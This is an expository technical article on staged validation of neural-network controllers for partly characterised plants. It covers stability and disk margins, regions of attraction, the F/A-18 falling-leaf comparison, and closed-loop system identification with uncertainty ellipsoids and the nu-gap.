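# Staged validation of learned controllers when the dynamics are only partly known

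## Control loops, stability margins and operating envelopes

A controller steers a physical system by measuring its behavior and adjusting an input in response, as a thermostat does with a furnace and an autopilot does with an aircraft's control surfaces. Engineers have traditionally derived the rule that turns measurements into inputs from a mathematical model of the system. A learned controller gets its rule from training, in which a program adjusts parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, until the controller scores well in simulation or on recorded data. A high score is weak evidence about conditions outside the training. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) point out in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* that standard training methods give no guarantee about how the controller and the machine will behave once they are connected.

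The problem is harder when the machine's dynamics aren't known exactly, as is usually the case, so engineers validate the controller in stages. They run experiments to measure how the machine responds, work out how wrong their model could be before control fails, try the controller in a narrow range of conditions, and widen the range as they gather evidence. The vocabulary for this comes from control theory, and nearly all of it can be explained using an example with a single state variable.

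### The loop and what engineers know about it

The plant is the physical system under control, including its actuators and sensors. The plant and controller form a closed loop when each one's output is the other's input, an arrangement called feedback. An equilibrium is a state that the loop stays in unless disturbed, such as level flight at constant speed. It is stable if the loop returns to it after a small disturbance.

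Take a plant whose state x is the deviation from the desired condition, and whose input is u:

dx/dt = ax + bu

In the system dx/dt = ax + bu, a is the rate at which a deviation x grows when the input u is zero, and b is the strength of the input's effect. With a = b = 1, an uncorrected deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The controller u = −2x applies an input twice the size of the deviation and in the opposite direction. The closed loop is then dx/dt = x − 2x = −x, so deviations shrink by the same factor every second.

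In practice, a and b come from measurements, which have errors. Engineers therefore work with an uncertainty set, which contains every plant consistent with the data and prior knowledge. Here that might be every pair (a, b) with both numbers between 0.8 and 1.2. A plant is partly characterised if it is known only to within such bounds.

A learned controller may also be only partly characterised. Some neural policies (controllers that are neural networks) compute the control input u from the current measurement alone. A recurrent controller also carries an internal state, a kind of memory, from one time step to the next. Junnarkar and colleagues write this memory as a vector and stack it with the plant's state to form the state of the whole loop. Engineers can read every number in the controller's vector, but they have seldom worked out what each one does, and in a large network they probably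 can't.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

Suppose the real plant responds g times as strongly to its input as the model predicts. Then dx/dt = (1 − 2g)x, and deviations shrink only if g is above one half. So the gain may halve before the loop goes unstable, and in this model no increase in gain destabilises it. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) defines the gain margins as these lower and upper limits, which here are 0.5 and infinity. Engineers often quote them in decibels, and a halving is a drop of about 6 dB.

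Delay is a different kind of error. Let the controller act on a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dx/dt = x(t) − 2x(t − τ)

As τ grows, the correction arrives later and the loop overshoots more. At the edge of instability, it oscillates at constant amplitude. Substituting such an oscillation, x = e^(jωt), gives jω = 1 − 2e^(−jωτ), where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. The real part requires cos ωτ = 1/2 and the imaginary part requires ω = 2 sin ωτ. So at the edge, ωτ is 60 degrees, ω is √3 (about 1.73 radians per second), and τ is about 0.60 seconds.

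The 60 degrees is the phase margin, the extra lag, measured as a fraction of a cycle, that takes the loop to the edge of stability when its gain stays the same. The 0.60 seconds is the delay margin. The two can change in opposite directions because a fixed delay takes up a larger part of a fast cycle than of a slow one. Doubling the controller gain to u = −4x raises the phase margin to 75.5 degrees, but the loop now oscillates at 3.87 radians per second at the edge of stability, and the tolerable delay drops to 0.34 seconds. The second controller is therefore more fragile on a machine with a slow computer or a slow sensor, even though it looks safer when judged only by gain and phase.

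### When gain and phase change together

Each classical margin varies one quantity and holds everything else fixed, but in real plants several quantities vary together. Seiler and colleagues compare the frequency responses of many hard disk drives with the simple model used for design. The curves agree up to a certain frequency, above which the drives differ from the model in gain and phase at the same time.

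In the running example, a loss of gain and an added phase lag can together bring the loop to the edge of stability even when each is within its own margin. With the gain at g times its nominal value and an extra phase lag of φ, the same calculation puts the edge at cos φ = 1/(2g). If the gain falls by 40 percent (g = 0.6), which is within the gain margin, the loop reaches the edge at a lag of 34 degrees, well within the phase margin of 60 degrees.

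Seiler and colleagues construct a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and gain margins of 0.2 and 2.1, which are respectable by ordinary standards, yet a small combined change in gain and phase destabilises it. They note that hand-designed controllers were mostly too simple to have this problem. An automated search over a rich class of controllers can produce it, because the optimiser may improve both classical margins while making the loop more sensitive to joint changes. Their remark is about computer-aided design in general, but training a neural network is also a search over a very rich class of controllers.

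The disk margin repairs this by letting gain and phase vary at the same time. It multiplies the loop by a complex number f, whose length is the change in gain and whose angle is the change in phase. In the balanced version, which treats an increase and a decrease by the same factor alike, f has the form

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α

where δ is any complex number of size less than α. When α is below 2, the possible values of f fill a disk around 1. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every f in the disk.

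Computing it takes a few lines. Write L for the loop transfer function, the factor by which one trip around the opened loop multiplies a sine wave of frequency ω. For the running example L = 2/(jω − 1). The perturbed loop reaches the edge of stability when 1 + fL = 0 at some frequency. Putting in the formula for f and rearranging turns this into

δ (S − 1/2) = 1, where S = 1/(1 + L)

S is the sensitivity, which measures how far feedback reduces or amplifies a disturbance at each frequency. If |δ| times |S − 1/2| stays below 1 at every frequency, no perturbation in the disk can bring the loop to the edge. So α is one divided by the largest value of |S − 1/2|. For the running example,

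|S − 1/2| = ½ √((9 + ω²) / (1 + ω²))

This is largest at ω = 0, where it equals 3/2, so the disk margin is α = 2/3. The disk crosses the real axis at (2 − α)/(2 + α) = 0.5 and at its inverse, 2, so changing the gain alone by any factor between 0.5 and 2 is safe. The guaranteed phase margin φ satisfies cos φ = 2/(0.5 + 2) = 0.8, which gives 36.9 degrees.

Both guarantees are weaker than the true classical margins of infinity and 60 degrees, but they also cover every combination of gain and phase change inside the disk. At g = 0.6, the disk guarantees 25 degrees of phase, while the true limit is 34. The guarantees are conservative partly because they apply the margin at the worst frequency to all frequencies. Seiler and colleagues also compute the margin separately at each frequency, which gives the full 60 degrees for the running example at √3 radians per second.

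In plants with several inputs, stability margins measured one input at a time can be correct and still miss instability that occurs when the inputs vary together. Seiler and colleagues show this with a simplified spinning satellite that has two inputs. Testing each input with the other at its nominal value gives an infinite upper gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees. But lowering one gain by 10 percent and raising the other by 10 percent makes the loop unstable. A disk margin that varies both inputs independently is about 0.1, which allows each gain to vary only between 0.905 and 1.105 times its nominal value.

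The frequency calculation also assumes a linear controller, which is a problem for neural policies. Junnarkar and colleagues restate the disk margin as a condition on signals over time, so it can cover nonlinear and recurrent controllers. Their proof bounds each block of the loop with a quadratic constraint.

### How wrong the plant model may be

A stability margin can be expressed as a limit on model error. If the true plant is the model times (1 + Δ), where Δ is a relative error that can vary with frequency, the margin limits how large Δ can be while the loop is still guaranteed to be stable.

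The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, guarantees that a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their largest gains is below 1. The idea is that a signal shrinks on every trip around the loop. For linear systems, the product only needs to be below 1 at each frequency separately.

One of the two systems here is the error Δ. The other is the rest of the closed loop as it acts on the error's signal, which is T = L/(1 + L) up to sign. For the running example T has gain 2/√(1 + ω²), so the loop is stable whenever

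|Δ| < ½ √(1 + ω²)

The relative error must stay under 50 percent at low frequency. The limit rises to 71 percent at 1 radian per second, 100 percent at √3 and roughly 500 percent at 10. This is convenient because models usually become less accurate as frequency rises.

Suppose the model omits an actuator that responds with time constant τ. The small-gain test passes for any τ below 1 second, and solving the equations directly gives the same limit. For a pure delay, the test passes up to about 0.59 seconds, and the true limit is 0.60. The test is often more conservative in larger systems, because it treats the error as having the worst possible phase at every frequency.

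The theorem also requires Δ to be stable, so here it does not cover errors in the growth rate a. Errors in a and b are easier to check directly from the equation. With u = −2x, the loop is stable exactly when 2b exceeds a. This holds for every plant in the uncertainty set, where a and b both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, because in the worst case (b = 0.8, a = 1.2) 2b is 1.6, which is still above a. If the data had been consistent with b as low as 0.5, the set would have included an unstable loop.

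The faster an unstable plant diverges, the higher the frequency up to which its model must be accurate. *Respect the Unstable*, the first Bode Lecture (Stein, 1989), built on Hendrik Bode's result that feedback that reduces sensitivity in one frequency band must raise it in another. The printed version (Stein, 2003) applies this to the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its deviations could grow at a rate of 6 per second, which Stein compares to balancing a one-foot stick. Fuselage flexing and the computers' sampling rate limited the trustworthy frequency range to about 40 radians per second. Given these two numbers, Stein's design could reach a phase margin of at most 35 degrees, below the military specification of 45. Several design teams had failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

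Stein's rule of thumb is that the model should be trustworthy up to a frequency at least ten times the growth rate, or about 10 radians per second in the running example. Bode's result applies to every linear controller, however it was designed. A smooth neural policy is approximately linear close to the equilibrium, so more training cannot remove the limit there.

### A limit on the input

Everything so far assumed that the controller can push as hard as it likes. No actuator can. Let the input stay between −1 and 1, so that the controller becomes

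u = −sat(2x)

where sat leaves a number alone if it lies between −1 and 1 and otherwise cuts it off at the nearer end. For |x| up to 0.5 nothing changes. The slope of the controller at the equilibrium is still −2, so every margin computed above is still exactly right.

When x exceeds 0.5, the input is at its limit and the equation becomes dx/dt = ax − b, which is negative only while x is below b/a. At b/a the actuator exactly balances the growth of the deviation, and past that point the deviation grows even at full input. By symmetry, the same holds for negative x. The region of attraction, meaning the set of starting states from which the loop returns to its equilibrium, is |x| < b/a, or |x| < 1 when a = b = 1.

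A Lyapunov function proves the same thing without solving the equation, which matters when nobody can solve it. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path of the loop within some region. If a bounded set of the form "V at most c" lies wholly inside that region, every path that starts in the set stays there and converges to the equilibrium. For example, V = x² changes at the rate 2x times dx/dt. This rate is −2x² in the linear zone of the nominal loop and 2|x|(a|x| − b) once the input saturates. Both are negative for 0 < |x| < b/a, so V certifies every interval |x| ≤ r with r < b/a, where b/a is the true boundary.

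No other controller with the same actuator does better, because when x is above b/a, dx/dt is at least ax − b > 0 for every permitted input. The set of states from which some permitted input can still bring the system back is called the null controllable region. *Power System Supplementary Damping Controllers in the Presence of Saturation* (2017) uses this region as a benchmark for a controller's estimated region of attraction on a power system with a growing 1.2 Hz oscillation.

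Comparing a few controllers on the plant with a = b = 1 shows that the stability margins have little to do with the region of attraction.

| Controller slope | Gain may fall to | Phase margin | Delay margin | Disk margin α | Region of attraction when the input is at most 1 in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 60° | 0.60 s | 0.67 | −1 to 1 |
| −4 | 0.25 | 75.5° | 0.34 s | 1.20 | −1 to 1 |
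| −20 | 0.05 | 87.1° | 0.076 s | 1.81 | −1 to 1 |

A tenfold increase in the slope makes the gain margin far larger but leaves the region of attraction unchanged. The region can also change while the margins stay the same. A neural network with a single unit, u = −tanh(2x), has slope −2 at the equilibrium and so has all the margins in the first row. But because tanh never reaches 1, the region of attraction shrinks slightly, to |x| < 0.957. Margins describe the loop in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Setting an operating envelope, the states and conditions in which the controller is allowed to run, therefore requires evidence about states away from the equilibrium.

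Stein points out that, in general, a loop around an unstable plant can be only locally stable when control is bounded. This applies to limits on an actuator's speed as well as its range. In a simulation of the X-29 with rate-limited control surfaces, small commands produced ordinary responses, though with heavy overshoot. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their rate limit, and at a slightly larger command the aircraft diverged. In a test programme that stopped just short of that command, the aircraft would have recovered every time.

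### The F/A-18's two control laws

Aircraft have been lost because adequate stability margins do not guarantee a large enough region of attraction. The US Navy lost several F/A-18 Hornets to an out-of-control motion known as the falling leaf. The original control law had passed validation that included linear analysis at many flight conditions and many randomised simulations, none of which revealed the motion. A revised control law later suppressed it in flight tests.

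Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas compared the original and revised control laws in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*. The two laws had similar classical gain and phase margins. More advanced linear tools favoured the revised law, but it was hard to tell what that meant for the falling leaf motion, which is inherently nonlinear. They therefore compared regions of attraction, looking for the largest ellipsoid of starting states from which each loop recovers, with each state scaled by its normal flight range. A Lyapunov function gave a guaranteed lower bound on the ellipsoid's size, and two million simulations per control law, searching for starting states that diverge, gave an upper bound.

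The size of the ellipsoid is between 2.0 and 2.3 for the original law and between 4.3 and 5.9 for the revised law. Width is proportional to the square root of this size, so the revised region is between 1.4 and 1.7 times as wide. The proven range of sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, grew from about 14 degrees either way to about 21. Chakraborty and colleagues call the proven ellipsoid a safe flight envelope.

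The size of the certified region depended heavily on the choice of Lyapunov function. The function derived from the linearised equations certified sizes of 0.005 and 0.008, hundreds of times too small to be useful. Getting close to the simulated limit required a search over fourth-degree polynomials. A certified region may therefore be small because of the Lyapunov function used in the proof, even when the controller is good.

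The larger ellipsoids also hold only for a cubic approximation of the aircraft's equations, at one flight condition and without actuator dynamics, so they are not quite guarantees about the aircraft itself. The approximation was within 10 percent of the fuller model at roughly nine in ten of the sampled states. That seems good enough for comparing two control laws, but someone setting a limit for pilots would want to know about the remaining tenth.

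### From a region of attraction to an envelope

In the running example, the nominal region of attraction is |x| < 1, but the uncertainty set shrinks the region that can be certified, even before anyone draws up an operating envelope. The certified region has to hold for every plant in the set. If a and b may each lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the worst plant has b/a = 0.8/1.2, so the certified region is |x| < 0.67. Better measurements enlarge it, which is much of the benefit of identification experiments. If an experiment narrows both numbers to within 5 percent of 1, the certified region grows to |x| < 0.90 with no change to the controller.

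Disturbances shrink the safe region. If wind, for example, adds a term between −0.1 and 0.1 to the right-hand side of the equation, the loop with the wider uncertainty set is safe only for |x| < 0.58. It settles to within 0.25 of the equilibrium but may not reach it. An engineer might then permit operation up to |x| = 0.5 and keep the rest as a safety margin.

A recurrent controller complicates this, because its memory is part of the state. Suppose the controller acts on a running average h of the measurements instead of on x itself:

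dh/dt = (x − h)/θ, u = −sat(2h)

Near the equilibrium of the nominal plant, the arithmetic is the same as for the slow actuator, and the loop is stable if the averaging time θ is below 1 second. Suppose θ = 0.5 and the plant starts at x = 0.9. If the memory has already settled at h = 0.9, the controller immediately pushes at full strength and x returns to zero. If the controller has just been switched on with h = 0, its output starts at zero, and x passes 1 after about 0.14 seconds. After that, no permitted input can return x to zero.

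The two runs have the same plant, weights and measured state, so an envelope defined only in terms of x would admit both. Engineers can exclude the bad start by letting the network process live measurements for a few seconds while the existing, trusted controller keeps control of the input. It is easy to see why this works when the network's memory is a single averaged number. If the memory is several hundred numbers that nobody has interpreted, engineers would have to determine by proof or testing which values are safe to start from.

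## Identification experiments and the uncertainty they leave

The ranges for a and b that determined the certified region in the running example were assumptions, but on a real machine they come from an identification experiment. Engineers drive the plant with a known input, record its response, and work out which plants could plausibly have produced the recording. The size and shape of the resulting uncertainty set depend heavily on how they design the experiment.

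### From a recording to an ellipsoid

Prediction error identification is a long-established way to fit a model to such a recording. *Model validation for control and controller validation in a prediction error identification framework* (Gevers, Bombois and colleagues, 2002) shows how to turn the fit into an uncertainty set.

Engineers begin by choosing a model structure, which is an equation of fixed form with unknown parameters. For the running example, let the plant move in steps of 0.1 seconds, so that

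(next x − x) / 0.1 = ax + bu + e

where e is a random disturbance. For any trial values of a and b, the equation predicts the next x from the current x and u. The fit picks the values that give the smallest sum of squared prediction errors over the whole recording.

This plant diverges if left alone, so the trusted controller has to stay on during the experiment. Engineers add a small random probing signal r to its output, which makes the input u = −2x + r. The right-hand side becomes

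(a − 2b)x + br + e

The fit therefore estimates a − 2b from how deviations die out under the controller, and b from the response to the probe. With 1,000 samples and typical (root-mean-square) sizes of 0.2 for the probe and 0.5 for the disturbance, the standard errors are about 0.13 for a − 2b and 0.08 for b. Together they give a standard error of 0.20 for a.

The covariance matrix P records how far the estimates would scatter if engineers repeated the experiment with fresh noise, and which errors tend to occur together. The uncertainty set is the ellipsoid

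(θ − θ̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (θ − θ̂) < χ

where θ is the list of parameters and θ̂ is the estimate. The number χ sets the probability that the ellipsoid contains the true parameters, and it comes from the chi-squared distribution. For 95 percent it is 5.99 with two parameters and 12.6 with six. As Gevers and colleagues note, the noise need not be Gaussian, because with enough data the central limit theorem makes the estimates approximately so. The 95 percent describes the procedure: over many repetitions, 95 percent of the ellipsoids would contain the true plant.

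If the estimates are a = b = 1, the ellipse runs from 0.50 to 1.50 in a and from 0.81 to 1.19 in b. It is tilted because an experiment that overestimates b tends to overestimate a as well. The region of attraction was |x| < b/a, so the tilt affects how large a region can be certified. Combining the largest a with the smallest b gives a certified region of |x| < 0.54, but that combination lies well outside the ellipse. The lowest ratio b/a inside the ellipse is 0.75, so engineers who use the ellipse instead of the separate ranges can certify |x| < 0.75 from the same data.

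### Testing a controller on the whole ellipsoid

*Robustness analysis tools for an uncertainty set obtained by prediction error identification* (Bombois, Gevers and colleagues, 2001) derives an exact test for whether a controller stabilises every plant in such an ellipsoid. Earlier work by the same group had enclosed the ellipsoid in a larger, standard kind of uncertainty set. A controller can fail on the added plants even if it stabilises every plant in the ellipsoid.

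The controller must stabilise the plant at the centre of the ellipsoid. The test then measures how far the parameters can move from the centre before the loop reaches the edge of stability. Rescale the parameters so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1, and let φ be the position in the ball. At a given frequency, the loop is on the edge when

Mφ = 1

where M is a row of complex numbers, one per parameter, computed from the controller and the fitted model. The entries of φ are real, so this is two conditions at once. The real part of M times φ must equal 1, and the imaginary part of M times φ must equal 0. The shortest φ that meets both points along the component of Re M at right angles to Im M. Its length is 1/μ, where μ is the length of that component:

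μ = √( |Re M|² − (Re M · Im M)² / |Im M|² )

When Im M is zero, μ is the length of M. The controller stabilises every plant in the ball if and only if μ is at most 1 at every frequency. If μ stays within this bound, no plant inside the ball is on the stability boundary. Every plant in the ball connects to the stable one at the centre by a continuous path, so all of them are stable. If μ exceeds 1 at some frequency, the ball contains a plant that the controller fails to stabilise.

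In the running example, u = −2x reaches the edge of stability when a − 2b = 0. The estimate of a − 2b is −1 and the ellipse extends 0.31 from it, so μ is 0.31 and the controller passes. For the gentler controller u = −1.2x, the estimate of a − 1.2b is −0.2 and the ellipse extends 0.35 from it, so μ is 1.75 and the controller fails. This controller would stabilise the plant with a = b = 1, but showing that would take about three times as many samples.

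Bombois and colleagues tried the test on a simulated plant, so they could check its results against the true dynamics. They recorded 1,000 samples with a simple controller of gain 3 in the loop, fitted a model, and designed a new controller with a phase margin of 57 degrees and a gain margin of 10 dB. The largest μ was 0.1313. The 95 percent ellipsoid could therefore grow by a factor of 7.6 in every direction before it included a plant that the new controller fails to stabilise.

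They also computed the worst performance over the ellipsoid, using a convex optimisation at each frequency. A constant disturbance of size 1 left an error of 0.083 in the designed loop, 0.102 with the true plant and 0.169 in the worst case. The loop was comfortably stable here, but a user who cares about accuracy should plan for about twice the designed error.

The test assumes a linear plant with one input and one output, a linear controller, and a model structure that contains the true plant. A smooth neural policy is only approximately linear, and only close to the equilibrium. The assumption about the model structure is probably the hardest to check.

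### Errors that more data do not remove

Random error shrinks as the recording gets longer. For a model with q parameters and N samples, Gevers and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimated frequency response as

(q/N) × (noise spectrum / input spectrum)

Four times as much data halves the typical error, and so does doubling the size of the input. Engineers can also concentrate the input at the frequencies where the controller most needs an accurate model.

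A wrong model structure causes an error that behaves quite differently. Suppose the running example has an actuator with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, which the model leaves out. Engineers probe the loop with a sine wave of 1 radian per second and fit a and b. One sine wave supplies two numbers, a gain and a phase, and the model has two parameters, so the fit is perfect. Working through the algebra gives

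b = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 and a = 1.25 × (1 + 0.2ω²) = 1.5

Both true values are 1. As the recording gets longer, the confidence ellipse shrinks around the wrong values. This error can also be dangerous. With the controller u = −20x, the fitted model tolerates a delay of 0.061 seconds, but the real plant tolerates only 0.041 seconds.

The model also fits a second experiment at 2 radians per second perfectly, with a = 2.25 and b = 1.25. With enough data, the two ellipses no longer overlap, which shows that no single pair (a, b) fits both recordings.

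Gevers and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting a full-order model, which has enough parameters to contain the true plant, so that only random error remains. Such a model is easier to get in simulation than on a machine with flexible parts and friction. Lennart Ljung's model error modelling keeps a simple model and fits a second, more flexible model to its errors. Stochastic embedding, by Graham Goodwin and others, treats the missing dynamics as a random process and estimates its variance from the data. Its original form works only for models that are linear in their parameters.

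### Other ways to describe the uncertainty

Robust control theory developed in the 1980s around a different description of uncertainty, a limit on the model's error at each frequency, which the small-gain test uses. Prediction error identification did not supply such a limit, and according to Gevers and colleagues, there was a huge gap between the two fields by the end of the decade. A frequency limit on the relative error Δ can include an actuator lag that no choice of a and b reproduces, but the small-gain test leaves out errors in the growth rate a, which the ellipse covers.

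Some researchers tried to get guaranteed bounds from data by assuming a hard limit on the noise and keeping every plant consistent with both. Gevers and colleagues object that engineers can seldom verify such a limit. The resulting sets of plants also tend to be large, because the method allows for the worst possible noise instead of averaging it out.

The chi-squared formula used for ellipsoids is an approximation for long recordings. Finite-sample bounds instead hold for a stated recording length, with a stated probability. Zhang, Ukil and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Complexity of the Robust LQG Regulator with Coprime Factors Uncertainty*, derived one for linear plants, possibly unstable, that a controller stabilises during the experiment. They carry the identification error through to the LQG cost of the final controller, and the bound shrinks in proportion to √(log T / T), where T is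 the length of the recording. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 samples cuts the bound by about 45 percent, close to the 50 percent reduction under the usual 1/√T scaling. The method does not require the plant's order to be known in advance.

Interval predictor models predict a range for the next output instead of estimating the true parameters. Fitting one means finding the narrowest range that contains all the data. In the running example, the prediction would be ax + bu ± γ, with a, b and γ to choose.

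To bound the probability that a new sample falls outside such a range, take N + 1 independent samples and fit the narrowest band that contains them all. Removing a single sample can change the band for at most three of the samples. If one of the N + 1 samples is treated as new, it falls outside the band fitted to the other N only if it is one of those three. Each sample is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability is at most 3/(N + 1). For N = 1,000 this bound is about 0.3 percent, and it holds whatever the distribution of the noise and whether or not the model structure is right.

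The samples have to be independent, but successive measurements from one run are not. The 0.3 percent figure also applies only to new data collected in the same way. A new controller produces different combinations of x and u, so the figure doesn't apply to the loop that engineers want to approve.

### A distance between plants that suits feedback

Comparing two plants by their responses without a controller can be misleading. If b = 1 in both, a plant with a = 0.1 diverges and a plant with a = −0.1 settles, so over time their responses differ without limit. Yet almost any reasonable controller treats the two alike. The nu-gap, which Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in 1993, is a distance that takes this into account. At each frequency, it compares the responses G₁ and G₂ of the two plants through

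κ = |G₁ − G₂| / ( √(1 + |G₁|²) √(1 + |G₂|²) )

The nu-gap is the largest value of κ over all frequencies if the plants satisfy a condition on their unstable modes and on how a curve formed from G₁ and G₂ winds around the origin. Otherwise it is 1. The denominator of κ shrinks differences at frequencies where both plants respond strongly, because feedback suppresses such differences. The two plants with a = 0.1 and a = −0.1 have a nu-gap of only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

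The same formula gives a stability margin for a controller u = −Cx when G₂ is replaced by −1/C, the plant response that would put the loop on the edge of stability. For a stable loop, the smallest value of κ over all frequencies is the generalised stability margin. A controller with margin m stabilises every plant whose nu-gap from the model is less than m.

For the model a = b = 1, the controller u = −2x has a margin of 0.32. The plant with a = 3 and b = 2 is at a nu-gap of 0.22 from the model, which is less than this margin, so u = −2x must stabilise the plant too. It does, since 3 − 4 is negative. The lower-gain controller u = −1.2x has a margin of only 0.09, so the nu-gap does not guarantee that it stabilises the plant. With this controller the loop diverges, since 3 − 2.4 is positive.

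Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2000) explain in *Model validation for robust control and controller validation* that the nu-gap condition is sufficient but not necessary when applied to an identified set. A controller can fail it and still stabilise every plant in the ellipsoid. They therefore use the exact test to judge a particular controller and the nu-gap to judge an experiment. If the largest nu-gap between the model and any plant in the ellipsoid is small, many controllers designed from the model will be safe. The natural comparison for this gap is the largest margin that any linear controller can achieve, which is 0.38 for the running example.

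### What data recorded under feedback can hide

The plants (1, 1) and (3, 2), writing a first and b second, also show how an experiment under feedback can fail to identify the plant. With u = −2x and no probing signal, both obey dx/dt = −x. Starting from the same state, they produce identical recordings of x and u, as does every other plant on the line a − 2b = −1, so more data or a better fitting method cannot separate them. If an engineer assumed (1, 1) and switched to u = −1.2x, the loop would be stable if the assumption was right but would diverge if the plant was (3, 2).

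A careless fit can do worse. The equation that best predicts x from u at the same instant is x = −u/2, which fits with no error. This is the controller's equation, u = −2x, rearranged, and it contains no information about the plant.

A probing signal removes the ambiguity. With u = −2x + r, the loops become dx/dt = −x + r and dx/dt = −x + 2r. Under a constant r = 0.1, the first settles at x = 0.1 and the second at x = 0.2. Recording under two different controllers also works here, because u = −3x makes deviations shrink at a rate of 2 in one plant and 3 in the other. Methods that evaluate a new controller directly from old recordings, without a plant model, face the same ambiguity if nothing disturbed the feedback rule.

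The size of the injected probe signal matters more than the size of the whole input. Slides from the Automatic Control group at Linköping University give the general formula, which is the variance formula above except that the denominator counts only the part of the input that comes from the probe. Input that the controller produces in response to noise doesn't reduce the random error, however large it is.

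Closed-loop experiments can be better than open-loop ones, even when the plant allows engineers to turn the controller off. In the second part of *Model validation for control and controller validation in a prediction error identification framework*, Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002) simulated a flexible transmission, a standard test problem for control design. They identified the same six parameters twice from 256 samples, once in open loop and once with a controller running, and chose the probes so that the output moved equally in both. They then tested one candidate controller on the 95 percent set from each experiment.

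| | Open-loop data | Closed-loop data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the probe | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Disturbance power relative to probe power in the output | 1.31 | 0.24 |
| Largest nu-gap from the model to the set | 0.221 | 0.110 |
| Largest margin any linear controller can achieve on the model | 0.469 | 0.465 |
| Largest μ for the candidate controller | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Worst peak sensitivity, with a limit of 6 dB | 5.97 dB | 5.00 dB |

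Feedback kept the output small, so the closed-loop experiment could use a probe with 5.5 times the variance of the open-loop one. The candidate controller passes comfortably on the closed-loop set but only narrowly on the open-loop set, even though the controller and the true plant are the same in both columns. A rejection may therefore be a reason to run a better experiment before redesigning the controller.

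### Neural models identified in closed loop

Identification can return a model that the trusted controller fails to stabilise in simulation, even though the same controller kept the real plant stable throughout the experiment. In the running example, this happens whenever the estimate of a is more than twice the estimate of b.

In *Closed-Loop Identification of Stabilized Models Using Dual Input-Output Parameterization*, Chen, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) identify linear plants using a method that produces only models the known controller stabilises. They fit the responses of the closed loop, under constraints that tie them to the controller, and then solve for the plant. The estimates approach the truth as data accumulate if the probe signal is independent of the noise and varied enough, and if the chosen form of the responses includes the true ones.

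*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for nonlinear plants, with neural networks as models. The running example illustrates the construction. Let S be the system that turns the probe r into x when there is no noise. For the plant (1, 1), S is dx/dt = −x + r, which is stable. Since u = −2x + r, the probe equals u + 2x, and substituting this into S gives dx/dt = x + u. This is the original unstable plant, recovered from a stable S and a copy of the controller.

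Meroi and colleagues represent S with a neural network, using architectures that are stable for every setting of the weights. They prove that the data-collection controller stabilises every model built this way, and that every plant the controller stabilises corresponds to exactly one such S. The first half of the proof requires the controller itself to be stable and its output to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. This excludes controllers with an integrator, a common component for removing steady errors. Anyone using a recurrent neural controller would first have to prove that it meets this requirement.

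The guarantee covers only the fitted model with the old controller. For the plant (3, 2), S is dx/dt = −x + 2r, which is valid, so a fitted model of (3, 2) would satisfy the guarantee even if the real plant were (1, 1). The guarantee implies nothing about the controller u = −1.2x.

The experiments are all simulations. In the hardest, the plant's state would roughly triple or quadruple at each step without the nonlinear controller that stabilizes it. Meroi and colleagues trained 40 models with each of four methods and ran each model in a closed loop with that controller. The loop was unstable in 10 of the 40 runs for an ordinary recurrent network trained on the recorded inputs, and in one of the 40 for a network trained inside a simulated closed loop. Both versions of the method that guarantees a stable loop had no unstable runs, as the theorem requires.

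But one of those two versions was still wrong about the plant in every run. It trained on the recorded inputs, as the ordinary network did, and both learned models that were stable without a controller. The version that learned S from the injected probe recovered the plant's unstable behaviour. A model can therefore satisfy the stability guarantee and still miss the plant's most important property, its instability.

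Meroi and colleagues showed on a simulated robot how well a closed loop can hide such errors. They scored predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. With a weak probe, the guaranteed model trained on recorded inputs scored 95 with the controller in the loop and −28 without it. The model trained on the probe scored 96 and 64. As measurement noise rose from the lowest level to the highest, the open-loop score also fell, from 83 to −7 for training on recorded inputs and from 87 to 61 for training on the probe. Feedback carries measurement noise into the recorded input, so a model trained on that input partly fits the noise as if it were plant behaviour. Training on the probe removes this error in linear loops and makes it much smaller in nonlinear ones.

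The paper also includes a finite-sample PAC-Bayes bound on the model's expected prediction error. The bound needs a good starting guess, such as a model of a related machine, and with one it became informative from four recorded trajectories onward. With four trajectories or fewer, ordinary fitting also fitted the noise. At four, it scored 68, compared with 87 for the starting guess without further training. Ordinary fitting caught up at around eight trajectories and did better than the bound-based training with more. The bound applies to a model drawn at random from an ideal distribution that the computation can only approximate, and Meroi and colleagues don't quantify the difference. It also covers only prediction error on new trajectories from the same kind of experiment, so it can't certify a different controller.

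### Refuting a model

Engineers usually check a fitted model against a fresh recording. If the prediction errors are much larger than the noise, or if they are correlated with past inputs, the model is wrong somewhere. Passing both checks is much weaker evidence that the model is right, because many other models may fit the recording equally well. Gevers and colleagues call a model validated when it belongs to the uncertainty set, and they point out that an experiment with a tiny input and few samples would validate almost any model.

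Fresh data don't help if they come from the same kind of experiment. A second recording under u = −2x without a probe agrees with every plant on the line a − 2b = −1, just as the first did. A second recording of the same sine wave agrees perfectly with the model that lacks the actuator lag. If x never exceeded 0.4 in any recording, no test on those recordings can reveal that the actuator loses force at 0.6. Engineers therefore repeat the identification as they widen the envelope.

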